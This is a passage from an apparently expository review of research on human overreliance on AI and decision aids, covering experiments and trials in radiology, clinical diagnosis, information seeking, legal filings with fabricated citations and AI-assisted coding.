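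Some readers may have ended their search early because they saw no marks. Alberdi and colleagues also suspected that some had noticed a suspicious area but dismissed it because the program had not marked it. These readers would have been using the program to judge whether an abnormality was cancer, although its makers designed it only to point out abnormalities.

A later eye-tracking experiment avoided the problem of unequal groups by having the same ten readers from Britain's National Health Service examine 60 cases both with and without AI. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, reports that for the cancers the AI missed, the median reader's detection rate fell from 71 per cent without the AI to 39 per cent with it. The size of the effect is uncertain because there were only ten readers and the cases were chosen to contain many AI errors, but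 its direction matches the 2004 result.

### Wrong ratings and risk estimates

Other programs also suggest how suspicious a marked area is. In 2023 Dratsch and colleagues studied how radiologists respond when such a suggestion is wrong. As Sánchez recounts, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for breast images that runs from normal to highly suspicious. Each image came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product, but the researchers had chosen these ratings themselves. The first ten suggested ratings were correct, to make the product seem credible, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

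| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings with a right suggestion | Correct ratings with a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The inexperienced radiologists showed little ability to tell good suggestions from bad ones. They gave the suggested rating about 80 per cent of the time when the suggestion was right, and an incorrect rating about 80 per cent of the time when it was wrong. At these rates they would have rated about 62 per cent of the 40 images correctly, compared with 70 per cent if they had copied every suggestion. The very experienced group would have rated about 71 per cent correctly.

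These falls in accuracy are measured from about 80 per cent, which was the radiologists' accuracy with right suggestions, not without help. The choice of baseline made a large difference in the prescribing experiment, where students missed dangerous drugs 69.5 percentage points more often when the alert failed than when it worked, but only 28.7 points more often than with no program at all. If right suggestions also helped the radiologists, wrong ones reduced their accuracy, compared with working alone, by less than the table implies.

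Sánchez also points out that the suggestions were wrong far more often than those of systems in clinical use, and that no patient's care depended on the ratings. The radiologists may have been more cautious because of the frequent errors, but they might have taken even more care with a real patient.

Part of the effect may not depend on the advice coming from a machine. Sánchez cites an experiment in which physicians received the same wrong advice but were told it came from either an AI or a human expert. Their diagnostic accuracy fell by a similar amount either way.

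*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues, 2026) reports a more mixed result with 20 trainee radiologists. The trainees read written reports of 15 invented breast cases, each with an AI estimate of cancer risk. For half of the readings, the researchers supplied a wrong estimate, at least 33 percentage points from the correct one.

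Trainees in their first three years chose the right next step, such as a biopsy or a follow-up scan, in 77.3 per cent of cases when the estimate was right and 45.3 per cent when it was wrong. In cancer cases, their accuracy fell from 92 to 48 per cent. Trainees in their fourth and fifth years, who had all completed a rotation in breast imaging, scored 90.7 per cent with right estimates and 89.3 per cent with wrong ones.

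The senior trainees therefore resisted wrong advice much better than even the very experienced radiologists in Dratsch's experiment, possibly because the tasks differed. The written reports described what the images would have shown, so a trainee who knew what the findings meant could see that the estimate was wrong. A radiologist reading a real image must first decide what it shows, and a suggestion can influence that decision too. The results may therefore be a poor guide to how well senior trainees would detect an AI's errors when reading scans.

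### Doctors and language models

A language model can give a doctor a whole diagnosis with reasons. Sánchez suggests that this is harder to check than a mark on an image, because checking it takes much the same reasoning as making the diagnosis. In breast screening and similar tasks, the marks show the doctor where to look again. No trial in the review directly tested Sánchez's suggestion.

One randomised trial tested what happens when a language model's advice is wrong. The 44 physicians had all completed a 20-hour course on using AI. They worked through six written cases and could consult the model's suggestions whenever they wished. One group received the suggestions unaltered. For the other group, the researchers inserted clinically significant errors into the suggestions for three of the cases. Despite the course, physicians in the second group reasoned less accurately.

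The trial cannot show whether the course reduced the effect, because it included no untrained physicians. It also had no group without a language model, so, like Dratsch's experiment, it measures how much worse physicians performed with wrong advice than with good advice. Because physicians could ignore the suggestions, the average effect may understate how much the errors misled those who read them.

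Liu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, mention a simulated diagnostic study that measured the performance of 223 health professionals with and without AI. Wrong AI recommendations reduced their accuracy to well below what it was without AI. They report that correct recommendations raised the probability of an accurate decision tenfold, but this presumably refers to the odds, because a probability above 10 per cent cannot increase tenfold.

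Doctors can also fail to benefit from a model that is usually right. In another trial that Sánchez reviews, 50 physicians worked on complex written cases using their usual reference sources, and some also had GPT-4. The median score was 76 per cent with GPT-4 and 74 per cent without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent. The trial did not establish whether the physicians dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression, which would be underreliance, or asked the model poor questions.

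*Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial* (Goh, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) found that physicians were willing to change their answers after advice from GPT-4. Fifty American physicians watched a video of an actor describing symptoms of a possible heart problem. Half saw a white man and half saw a Black woman. The physicians answered four multiple-choice questions, and after each one they saw or requested GPT-4's advice and could revise the answer. Average scores rose from 47 to 65 per cent among those who saw the man and from 63 to 80 per cent among those who saw the woman.

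The physicians in this trial improved with AI advice, but none of the advice was deliberately wrong, so the trial could not show how they would respond to errors. At first, only 12 per cent answered the most difficult question correctly, by sending the patient to the emergency department, while 62 per cent chose a stress test within two or three days. When Goh and colleagues put the same case to a version of ChatGPT from May 2024, it sometimes recommended the stress test too. Advice from that version could have confirmed the error that most physicians had already made. The physicians' scores rose because they were willing to revise their answers, and that willingness might also have led the few who were right to change their minds.

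### Errors the AI made by itself

Researchers can avoid planting errors in an AI's advice by using a task on which it often fails anyway. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) had 13 family doctors in Madrid conduct 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients, whose cases were chosen to be unusually difficult. A program followed each conversation and suggested possible diagnoses as it went on. The doctor could see these suggestions in 140 consultations but not in the other 120.

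Doctors could submit up to three diagnoses. After adjustment for differences between doctors and cases, the correct diagnosis was among them 74.6 per cent of the time with the suggestions visible, compared with 62.3 per cent without. The doctors could not use any other reference source, so the program may add less in an ordinary clinic. One of the three researchers worked for the company that makes the program.

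The hidden suggestions allowed the researchers to estimate how often a doctor would have made the program's mistake without seeing it:

| | Suggestions visible | Suggestions hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Consultations in which the program's main suggestion was wrong | 51 | 47 |
| Doctor's first diagnosis matched the wrong suggestion | 29 (56.9%) | 19 (40.4%) |

When the program's advice was wrong, doctors made the same mistake 57 per cent of the time if they could see the advice and 40 per cent of the time if it was hidden. Without the hidden suggestions, all of the 57 per cent might have been attributed to doctors following the advice. Some shared mistakes are expected because the program based its suggestions on the answers to the doctor's own questions. If the doctor failed to ask about an important symptom, the program would lack that information too.

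The remaining difference, about 17 percentage points after adjustment, was not statistically significant (95 per cent confidence interval –2.7 to 36.8 points). The results are consistent with no overreliance, but also with wrong suggestions nearly doubling the number of matching errors. The study had fewer than 100 consultations in which to detect an effect, so it does not show that overreliance was absent.

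An exploratory analysis suggests that the harm may lie in easy cases. Doctors gained most from the program in the hardest cases, but in the easiest quarter their accuracy was about eight points lower with it. Doctors are probably already right in easy cases, so a suggestion has little to correct but can still mislead them. The pattern is less reliable because the researchers measured difficulty by how well doctors did without the program in the same study. If those doctors happened to be lucky on a case, it would count as easy and tend to make the program look worse.

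### A chatbot in a working hospital

The largest of the language-model trials, with 2,069 participants and 111 specialists, took place in routine care. Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, tested a chatbot at two hospitals in western China where many patients see a specialist without a referral. The chatbot asked patients about their symptoms and then gave the specialist a report with a preliminary diagnosis and suggested tests. Consultations averaged 3.14 minutes for patients who had used the chatbot by themselves and 4.41 minutes for those who had not.

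Specialists spent only about 15 seconds reading each report, so they had little time to evaluate it before they met the patient. The researchers checked whether specialists were simply adopting the reports' contents by testing whether a classification program could tell their notes on chatbot patients from their notes on other patients. The program could not do so reliably, and the researchers found no significant differences in the diagnoses, tests or treatments recorded in the notes. They called this compelling evidence that specialists were not directly adopting the chatbot's output.

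The result is good evidence against wholesale copying that would have changed the notes in a recognisable way. It is much weaker evidence against overreliance. If the chatbot usually suggested what the specialist would have written anyway, a specialist could adopt every suggestion without leaving a detectable mark. The specialists' notes contradicted the chatbot's reports in only 2.8 to 5.7 per cent of cases, depending on the part of the consultation. (Many notes were blank in the relevant part, so no one could compare them.)

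A small amount of overreliance would be almost impossible to detect by comparing whole groups of notes. If the chatbot's diagnosis were wrong for 4 per cent of patients and specialists adopted half of those diagnoses, only about 14 of the 691 patients who used the chatbot alone would receive a wrong diagnosis as a result. The specialists also said that they used the suggestions. Of the 111 specialists, 72 found the chatbot useful in making decisions, and 63 of these named its preliminary diagnoses as one of its most valuable features.

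### Comparing planted errors with routine care

Experiments that plant errors in an aid's advice estimate how often people follow the aid when it is wrong, while trials in routine care usually estimate whether people do better with it overall. An aid can improve the average result even if its users accept most of its errors, as in Skitka's flight simulation. A positive trial can therefore be consistent with an experiment in which people often followed wrong advice.

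A routine trial would have to be very large to detect overreliance from average accuracy. Suppose an aid errs in 2 per cent of cases and half of those errors lead the doctor to a wrong decision. The aid then causes one wrong decision per 100 patients. With 1,000 patients in each group and accuracy of about 80 per cent, chance alone would often produce a difference of nearly two percentage points between the groups. Any benefit from the aid's correct advice would make the effect even harder to detect.

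The experimental rate of accepting errors may not apply to an aid that errs less often, so multiplying it by the aid's real error rate may not be a sound way to combine the two kinds of study. Real error rates vary more than critics of these experiments sometimes assume. Sánchez describes an external check of the Epic Sepsis Model, a program that hundreds of American hospitals had used to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model missed two-thirds of cases, and about 88 per cent of its alerts were false. For an aid like that, an experiment with many planted errors may be fairly realistic.

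The best evidence on overall results comes from MASAI, a Swedish breast-screening trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported reading or to the usual reading by two people. Sánchez reports that AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 with the usual method. Cancers appearing between screening rounds, where those missed at screening would be expected to show up, were no more common with AI support (1.55 per 1,000 against 1.76). Some readers may still have overlooked cancers because the AI did not flag them, but if so, the additional cancers found with its help made up for this.

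Results with older screening software were less favourable. Patient Care Online's *Computer-Aided Reading of Mammograms Crashes* reported on a study by Joshua Fenton and his colleagues of more than 429,000 mammograms. After American screening centres introduced computer-aided detection, biopsies rose by 20 per cent and readers more often recalled women who did not have cancer. Some readers may have recalled women because the software marked areas they would otherwise have judged harmless. The study could not show how carefully readers examined those areas, and other changes at the centres may have contributed.

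Unnecessary biopsies harm patients, but most studies of overreliance measure only doctors' decisions. Experiments with invented patients cannot measure harm. In a hospital, a pharmacist might stop a dangerous prescription before the patient takes it, or a later test might correct a wrong diagnosis, so the number of wrong decisions is a poor guide to the number of injured patients. Tao and colleagues measured the length of consultations and how patients and doctors felt about them, but not whether patients recovered. Even MASAI did not measure deaths from breast cancer, or how many of the extra cancers it detected would never have caused harm.

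To connect overreliance with harm, researchers have to find cases in which the aid was wrong and trace what happened to the patients. A study of electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity) did part of this. *Black Box Warning*, an article about language models in the treatment of infectious diseases, reports that clinicians in the study accepted a computer's wrong diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, in a quarter of cases. In 10 per cent, patients received unnecessary drugs to control the rhythm or prevent blood clots. Drugs that prevent clots can cause serious bleeding. But without a comparison group of clinicians who read the same recordings unaided, we can't tell how many of the patients would have received the drugs anyway.

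## Overreliance on language models in information seeking, legal work and programming

A general-purpose chatbot answers questions about films, contract law and computer code in the same fluent prose, but how often it errs depends on the question. This makes its reliability harder to measure than that of breast-screening software, which a hospital can test on the one job it does. Someone who has asked a chatbot 50 cooking questions without finding a mistake has learned little about how well it will answer a question on tenancy law. Even that experience becomes out of date if the maker replaces the underlying model.

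This unevenness may not keep users alert. In the 1993 monitoring experiment, people whose automation varied in reliability caught far more of its failures than people whose automation was steady, but they could see each failure on a gauge if they looked. A chatbot's wrong answer usually looks just like a right one, and often the screen shows nothing to compare it with. To check the answer, the user has to find another source, on a subject they may have asked about because they knew little about it.

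Legal citations follow a standard format, which a model can easily fill in with a case that does not exist. A lawyer can only find out whether the case is real by checking, as Damien Charlotin, a researcher who collects such incidents, explained in The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026). Program code can run normally and still give wrong results, an error that *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (2025) calls a logical bug.

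A chatbot's stated confidence may not help users judge whether its answer is correct. John, Singh and Panachakel (2026), in *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?*, tested three chatbots on Indian contract law and calculated how often each was wrong while expressing high confidence. The rate was 6.7 per cent for ChatGPT, 15.0 per cent for Perplexity and 31.7 per cent for Meta AI. Meta AI often applied outdated rules, yet its average confidence was 9.1 out of 10.

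### Answering instead of saying "I don't know"

In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) ran five experiments with 3,132 participants to study how having an AI available affects people's willingness to admit they don't know an answer. All participants received the same six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could decline to answer any of them. The researchers chose details that online text seldom mentions, because a language model trained mostly on such text would probably get them wrong. The model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always answered incorrectly.

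In the first experiment, participants could send each question to the model. The model failed to respond to about a tenth of requests, so the researchers repeated the experiment with recorded wrong answers. In the replication, participants declined to answer 44 per cent of the questions without the AI and 3 per cent with it.

In the last three experiments, some participants earned 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one, while declining cost nothing.

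| Experiment | Paid for accuracy | Declined, no AI | Declined, with AI | Correct, no AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (live AI) | No | 36% | 6% | | |
| Replication (recorded answers) | No | 44% | 3% | | |
| Third | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| Third | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| Fourth (payment reminders) | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| Fourth (payment reminders) | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
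| Fifth (advice shown unasked) | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| Fifth (advice shown unasked) | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

Payment made participants more careful with the AI. In the third experiment, they consulted it on an average of 4.93 of the six questions, compared with 5.44 without payment, and answered more questions correctly. When the researchers reminded them of the payment at every question, they also declined to answer a little more often, but still far less often than people without AI.

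Under this payment rule, a person should answer only if they are more likely to be right than wrong. In the third experiment, paid participants with the AI answered 17 per cent of questions correctly, declined 2 per cent and got about 81 per cent wrong, losing an average of 6.4 cents per question. Those without the AI also answered too often, but they lost only about 1.3 cents per question.

The researchers wanted the AI to be wrong so that following it could not count as sensible delegation. But the participants did not know that the AI would fail on these questions, and someone whose chatbot usually gets film questions right could reasonably have expected it to do so again. GPT-5.5 and two other recent models often answered most of the six questions correctly, though all three failed on the hardest. The experiments therefore show that people often don't recognise when a question is beyond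 an AI's ability. Marcoccia and colleagues note that no one has tested whether an AI that is usually right would reduce "I don't know" answers by as much.

The fall in correct answers is more worrying than the fall in refusals. Across the unpaid groups in the last three experiments, people were right on 27.5 per cent of questions without the AI and 9.2 per cent with it. This means that on at least 18 of every 100 questions, people who would have been right without the AI gave a wrong answer with it. Participants were also much more confident with the AI. In the third experiment, unpaid participants rated their confidence at 76 out of 100 with it and 30 without it.

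The researchers compared separate groups, so they did not have to ask participants for a first answer, and asking might have made participants more careful. But they did not record whether participants who rejected the AI's answer had looked it up elsewhere.

### "Cognitive surrender" and its benefits

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) used a chatbot that was right about half the time, so their experiments also measured what people gain from it. Participants solved seven puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs five.

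The chatbot ran on GPT-4o. For each puzzle, hidden instructions made it give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random, with a short explanation. Participants could consult or ignore it. The first experiment had 359 participants, of whom 121 worked without the chatbot.

| | No chatbot | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles solved correctly | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
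| Puzzles on which participants consulted it | | 54.4% | 52.8% |
| Consultations in which they followed its answer | | 92.7% | 79.8% |

Correct chatbot answers raised people's accuracy by about 25 percentage points, and wrong answers lowered it by about 14. If people behaved the same way regardless of the chatbot's error rate, it would improve their overall accuracy as long as more than about 36 per cent of its answers were correct. The same calculation gave a threshold of about 41 per cent for the prescribing alerts, whose users also made many errors without them.

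The 79.8 per cent overstates the share of people whom the chatbot misled. Its wrong answers were the ones that people tend to give anyway, so many participants who "followed" it would have made the same mistake alone. The 14-point drop in accuracy is a better measure of the harm, but it includes puzzles on which participants never opened the chat. If the chatbot had no effect on those puzzles, a wrong answer lowered accuracy by about 27 points where participants did consult it, and a right answer raised it by about 46.

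In another experiment, with 450 participants, some received 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer, and learned immediately after each puzzle whether they had solved it. They rejected 42.3 per cent of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0 per cent among the other participants. They also followed its right answers slightly more often (92.2 against 87.6 per cent), so they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Because the same people received both the payment and the feedback, the experiment cannot separate the effects of the two.

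Everyone in this experiment also solved one puzzle without the chatbot, which gives a baseline for each group:

| | No reward or feedback | Reward and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| No chatbot | 42.4% | 64.2% |
| Chatbot right | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| Chatbot wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |

Reward and feedback raised accuracy most on the puzzle without the chatbot. Participants who received them rejected wrong chatbot answers twice as often as the others. However, because they were more accurate alone, a wrong chatbot lowered their accuracy by about 19 points, compared with 12 points for the others. The difference between 19 and 12 is uncertain because each group's accuracy without the chatbot was measured with only one puzzle per person.

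Shaw and Nave call the pattern "cognitive surrender", which they define as adopting an AI's output with minimal scrutiny. They distinguish it from cognitive offloading, such as using a calculator for one step while still thinking through the problem, and from automation bias, which they associate with particular omission and commission errors. But Mosier and Skitka's original account of automation bias was already broader, so it is hard to see what the new term adds. A participant's final answer also does not show how much they scrutinized the AI's output.

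Shaw and Nave go further and propose that AI is a third system of human thinking, alongside intuition and deliberation. Wharton Executive Education (2026), part of the business school where both work, summarises their view as saying that this third system now influences decisions as much as the other two. Experiments that use puzzles with a chatbot beside every question cannot establish that. Shaw and Nave accept that deferring to a better system can be the best choice.

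### What workers say about their own thinking

In 2025, Hao-Ping Lee and colleagues surveyed knowledge workers about their use of generative AI. Those with more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking, while those with more confidence in their own ability reported more.

The survey cannot show whether the first group missed more errors. They may have thought less about the AI's answers because their tasks were easy and the answers were good. Workers also cannot report checks they skipped without noticing, which is the behaviour that matters most here. Even sincere reports can be wrong, as with the pilots who "remembered" signs of fire that had never appeared.

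### How lawyers and law students use AI

Companies that sell legal databases have tried to prevent invented citations by having a language model search real documents before it answers. Earlier tests cited in *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) found that the AI tools of Lexis and Westlaw gave incorrect information 17 to 34 per cent of the time, compared with 43 per cent for GPT-4. Those results concern older models and are now mainly of historical interest. *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (2026) points out that general fact-checking criteria do not always work for legal answers, which makes such rates hard to measure. For example, a cited case may be real but not support the argument.

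A tool's error rate does not measure how much its users over-rely on it. If 20 of a tool's 100 answers are wrong, a lawyer who catches 90% of the errors will use two wrong answers, and one who catches half will use ten. Experiments with law students have often not measured overreliance. According to *Legal Retrieval for Public Defenders* (2026), Schwarcz and Choi found in 2023 that language models helped students draft legal documents faster. Faster drafting is a benefit, but students can also save time by not checking the drafts. To measure overreliance, researchers would have to compare the errors these students left in with the errors of students who worked without a model.

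The same paper describes a public defenders' office that considered using AI. Experienced defenders sent 100 queries to NotebookLM, a Google program that answers from documents the user supplies. They found invented or incorrect references, as well as answers that missed the legal context. These lawyers were looking for faults, so the exercise does not show how many faults they would have noticed while preparing a case under time pressure. The exercise and interviews cited in the paper suggest that some lawyers are wary of these tools, as 85 per cent of the public defenders interviewed doubted that AI could reliably verify research.

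John and colleagues also surveyed 380 Indian law students. Students who had come across fabricated citations several times rated their own checking at 4.2 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.8 among those who had never seen one. The researchers suggest that students start checking after an error surprises them. But students who check more will find more fabricated citations, and a survey taken at one time cannot separate these explanations.

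Some lawyers fail to check a language model's output even after a warning. The best-known case is *Mata v. Avianca*, in which two New York lawyers filed a brief in 2023 that cited at least six court decisions ChatGPT had invented. When the court and the opposing lawyers questioned the decisions, they at first stood by them. According to Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, the two lawyers also submitted supposed copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had generated too. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000.

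The Straits Times reported on a 2026 Louisiana case in which a law clerk found fabricated quotations in a draft that a lawyer had written with the chatbot Claude. The lawyer asked Claude to correct them and filed the result without reviewing it. The judge found seven quotations that either did not appear in the cited decisions or misrepresented them.

In Parasuraman and Manzey's model of complacency, people resume some checking after they notice a failure. The Louisiana lawyer knew about a failure but treated it as something the chatbot could fix. In both cases, the lawyers went back to the tool that had made the error instead of checking its output against an independent source, even though lawyers can easily look up a case.

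### Why the count of court cases gives no rate

Charlotin's database collects court decisions that deal with material invented by generative AI. By November 2026, it contained 2,334 cases from around the world (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). The database normally includes a case only if the court found or implied that someone had relied on such material, though Charlotin makes some exceptions for unconfirmed allegations.

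Hicks (2026) notes in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* that most of the cases involve people who represent themselves. In *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, the barrister Matthew Lee (2026) provisionally classifies 64 of 100 entries as involving such people and 18 as involving lawyers and law firms. He warns that these numbers do not show which group makes more errors, and that an entry does not prove that anyone used AI.

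The number of recorded cases depends on five quantities multiplied together:

1. the number of court filings
2. the share of filings that someone drafted with AI
3. the share of those drafts that contained invented material
4. the share of faulty drafts in which the person who filed them failed to remove it
5. the share of faulty filings that a court noticed and discussed in a decision that reached the database

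Only the fourth measures overreliance, and it cannot be calculated from the total number of cases. Even if courts noticed and recorded every faulty filing, 1,000 cases could come from 1,000 faulty drafts that nobody corrected, or from 100,000 faulty drafts of which the writers corrected 99 per cent.

*AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings*, an article by the legal software company Clio, divides more than 955 recorded American incidents by about 40 million cases filed since the start of 2023, which gives a rate of roughly one in 41,000. But the 40 million include all the cases in which nobody used AI, and, as the article acknowledges, the 955 exclude errors that nobody caught. The rate of recorded incidents among all lawsuits is therefore almost no guide to how carefully people who use AI check its citations.

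Many incidents probably never reach the database. The Volokh Conspiracy's *In One Day (Mar. 31), 17 U.S. Court Decisions* (2026), a post on a blog written mostly by law professors, gives three reasons. Courts and opponents probably overlook many invented citations, judges do not always mention the ones they find, and most American decisions come from state trial courts whose rulings are hard to search.

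The use of AI in legal work is also rising quickly. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) cites a survey in which the share of legal professionals using generative AI rose from 14 to 26 per cent in a year. Hicks cites another survey, in which 96 per cent of summer associates (law students who work at a firm over the summer) said they used AI at work, up from 80 per cent a year earlier.

For the same reason, a falling count does not show that people have become more careful. Robert reports that Charlotin recorded 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third. Charlotin attributes this 19 per cent decline largely to better AI. If the use of AI doubled while models became 60 per cent less likely to invent material, the count would fall by a similar amount, 20 per cent, without any change in how people check AI output.

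Errors may also have become harder to notice. Calvert (2026), in *A Ceaseless Struggle*, cites a February decision in which a federal appeals court observed that the problem now often takes the form of false quotations or statements of law. A search for a case's name can show that the case does not exist, but checking a quotation requires opening the decision, and checking whether the decision supports the argument requires reading it. Filers and courts may therefore both miss more of these errors. Charlotin told Robert that he did not think there were that many cases, all things considered. He may be right, but his count cannot confirm this because it leaves out errors that nobody noticed.

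### Security flaws in generated code

A programmer can often find errors in generated code by running it, but this rarely exposes a security flaw, because insecure code may do everything the programmer asked. For example, a program that connects to a bank should check the server's certificate to confirm its identity. A program that accepts any certificate will still connect to the real bank, but it will also connect to an impostor.

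In an early experiment on this problem, published in 2023, Neil Perry and colleagues gave 47 students and professionals five security-related tasks in Python, JavaScript and C. Some participants had help from Codex, an OpenAI model that generated code. Those with Codex wrote significantly less secure code and were more likely to believe that their code was secure. *Usage, Effects and Requirements for AI Coding Assistants in the Enterprise* (2026) adds that participants who trusted the AI less and put more work into their prompts wrote more secure code. Their distrust may have protected them, or they may have been better programmers who had more reason to doubt the AI.

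Other early experiments were more favourable to the assistants. *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (Mousavi, Islam and colleagues, 2026) summarises two of them. In a study of 58 students by Sandoval and colleagues, those who used Codex wrote more correct code and had at most 10 per cent more critical security bugs. Asare and colleagues studied 25 students and professionals and found that the coding assistant GitHub Copilot improved security on a complex problem but made no significant difference on a simpler one.

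These results show that people write insecure code without AI too. Another study found security weaknesses in about 30 per cent of the AI-generated snippets it examined in projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Programmers had accepted those snippets, but the study didn't compare them with human-written code for the same purposes, so we can't tell whether AI made the projects less secure. Asare and colleagues attempted such a comparison by giving Copilot the beginning of code in which a person had introduced a security flaw. Copilot reproduced the flaw in only about a third of cases.

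### Whether developers notice the flaws

Mousavi and colleagues studied 44 professional developers with at least a year's experience of Java. Each developer did one task with Copilot and another without AI, and the researchers varied the order of the tasks and which one came with Copilot. One task was to set up a secure connection to a server, where accepting any certificate is a common mistake. The other was to let a program count a user's unread emails with the user's permission. The developers could search the internet during both tasks, and the researchers told them that their code would be assessed for security.

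The developers' code was more likely to work when they used Copilot. The code was not significantly more secure, although some kinds of mistake became slightly less common. Only two developers explicitly considered security in their requests to Copilot, and many did not realise that their finished code was insecure.

This is weaker evidence of overreliance than Perry's result. The developers also made security mistakes without Copilot, so an insecure program does not show that Copilot misled its author. The null result is also imprecise, because only 22 developers did each task with Copilot and 22 without it. Even a difference of 25 percentage points in the share of secure programs could have been due to chance. Copilot ran on GPT-4o at the time, and newer models may write safer code.

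What developers ask for may matter as much as how they check the result. *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026), a study of professional software engineers, found that coding assistants produced plausible code with incomplete security unless someone explicitly asked for secure code. Mousavi and colleagues later asked Copilot directly about security, which corrected some of the mistakes but not all. A developer who asks therefore still has to check the answer.

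*Cognitive Biases in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) examined step by step how developers decide what to accept from language models. The most common bias was a preference for a quick result over a good one, which appeared in 156 actions, 46 of which the developers later reversed. Developers often adopted suggestions without question, especially on complex tasks. One pasted in ChatGPT's code for reading a file and immediately got an error message. That kind of mistake wastes a few minutes, but a security flaw produces no error message and may stay in the program for years.

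The same study also found underreliance. One developer asked ChatGPT for help with a fault but dismissed its response because of his own incorrect assumptions. Another lost confidence after two wrong suggestions. A general warning to distrust the assistant could make underreliance more common. *Usage, Effects and Requirements for AI Coding Assistants in the Enterprise* describes a study in which developers already mistrusted the security of AI-generated code but rarely found problems in it. The code may have had few problems, or the developers may not have known what to look for.

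## Which people and working conditions make overreliance more likely

People who use the same aid in the same conditions can differ greatly in how often they follow its wrong advice. In Skitka's flight simulation, nearly a quarter of the students followed all of the aid's wrong instructions. If a questionnaire could identify such people in advance, an employer could supervise them more closely or give them different work.

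### Questionnaires, personality and age

In 1993 Indramani Singh, Robert Molloy and Raja Parasuraman published a questionnaire called the Complacency Potential Rating Scale. It asks people how far they agree with statements about automated devices, including everyday ones such as cash machines. High scorers have more confidence in automation. The researchers used the word "potential" because they expected this attitude to cause poor monitoring only in some conditions, such as when the person is also busy.

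Higher scores were associated with detecting fewer of an automated system's failures, but only among people who already scored high. In that group the correlation was –0.42, so the score accounted for about 18 per cent of the variation in detection. Confidence in automation may do harm only when it is strong. However, a real correlation usually looks weaker in a group of people with similar scores, and researchers who examine subgroups separately have more chances to find a correlation by accident. This evidence is too weak to justify using the scale to screen staff.

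Studies of broader personality traits have also produced weak results, perhaps partly because monitoring experiments tend to be small. The 1993 monitoring experiment had 40 participants, and with that number researchers would usually miss a correlation of 0.2.

Age seems to matter mainly under heavy load. Older adults monitored automation about as well as younger adults when they had little else to do, but detected fewer failures when they had several tasks at once. This may be because older people find it harder to divide their attention, rather than because they trust machines more. If so, they would also miss more problems than younger adults when monitoring the same gauges without automation.

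Experience with the task itself is more clearly linked to reliance. Very experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions better than inexperienced ones, and Rosbach and colleagues found a similar pattern among their 28 pathology experts. The experts' reliance on the AI's estimates, measured on a scale from 0 to 1, fell by about 0.06 with each step up in experience (under five years, five to ten, ten to 15, and over 15), though only two experts were in the lowest group. Experts who felt more confident in their unaided estimates also relied on the AI slightly less. Lower reliance protects people from bad advice, but it also means they miss some good advice.

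### Knowledge of AI

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, proposed that reliance on AI first rises with knowledge of it and later falls. They expected people who know nothing about AI to distrust it, people who know a little to overestimate both their understanding and the AI, and people who know a lot to recognise its limits.

One study tested 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants judged from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own country's military or an enemy's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they completed ten rounds under a time limit. In most rounds they gave an answer, received a recommendation from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst", and could then change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the recommendation was right and whether they described the adviser as extensively tested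 or still in training.

Horowitz and Kahn combined each person's knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience of using it into an index from 0 to 1. They estimated with a statistical model that people with the lowest score changed their answer after 20 per cent of the AI's recommendations, compared with 25 per cent for people with middle scores and 16 per cent for people with the highest score.

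Very few respondents knew enough about AI to test the last part of that curve. The average score was 0.23, and only 25 of the 9,016 respondents answered both knowledge questions correctly. The published coefficients give a rate of about 19 per cent at a score of 0.9, roughly the highest anyone reached. The 16 per cent appears to be the model's prediction for a perfect score, which nobody had. The raw averages also rose and then fell, so the curve is not just a product of the model. But the people with the most knowledge probably behaved much like those with the least.

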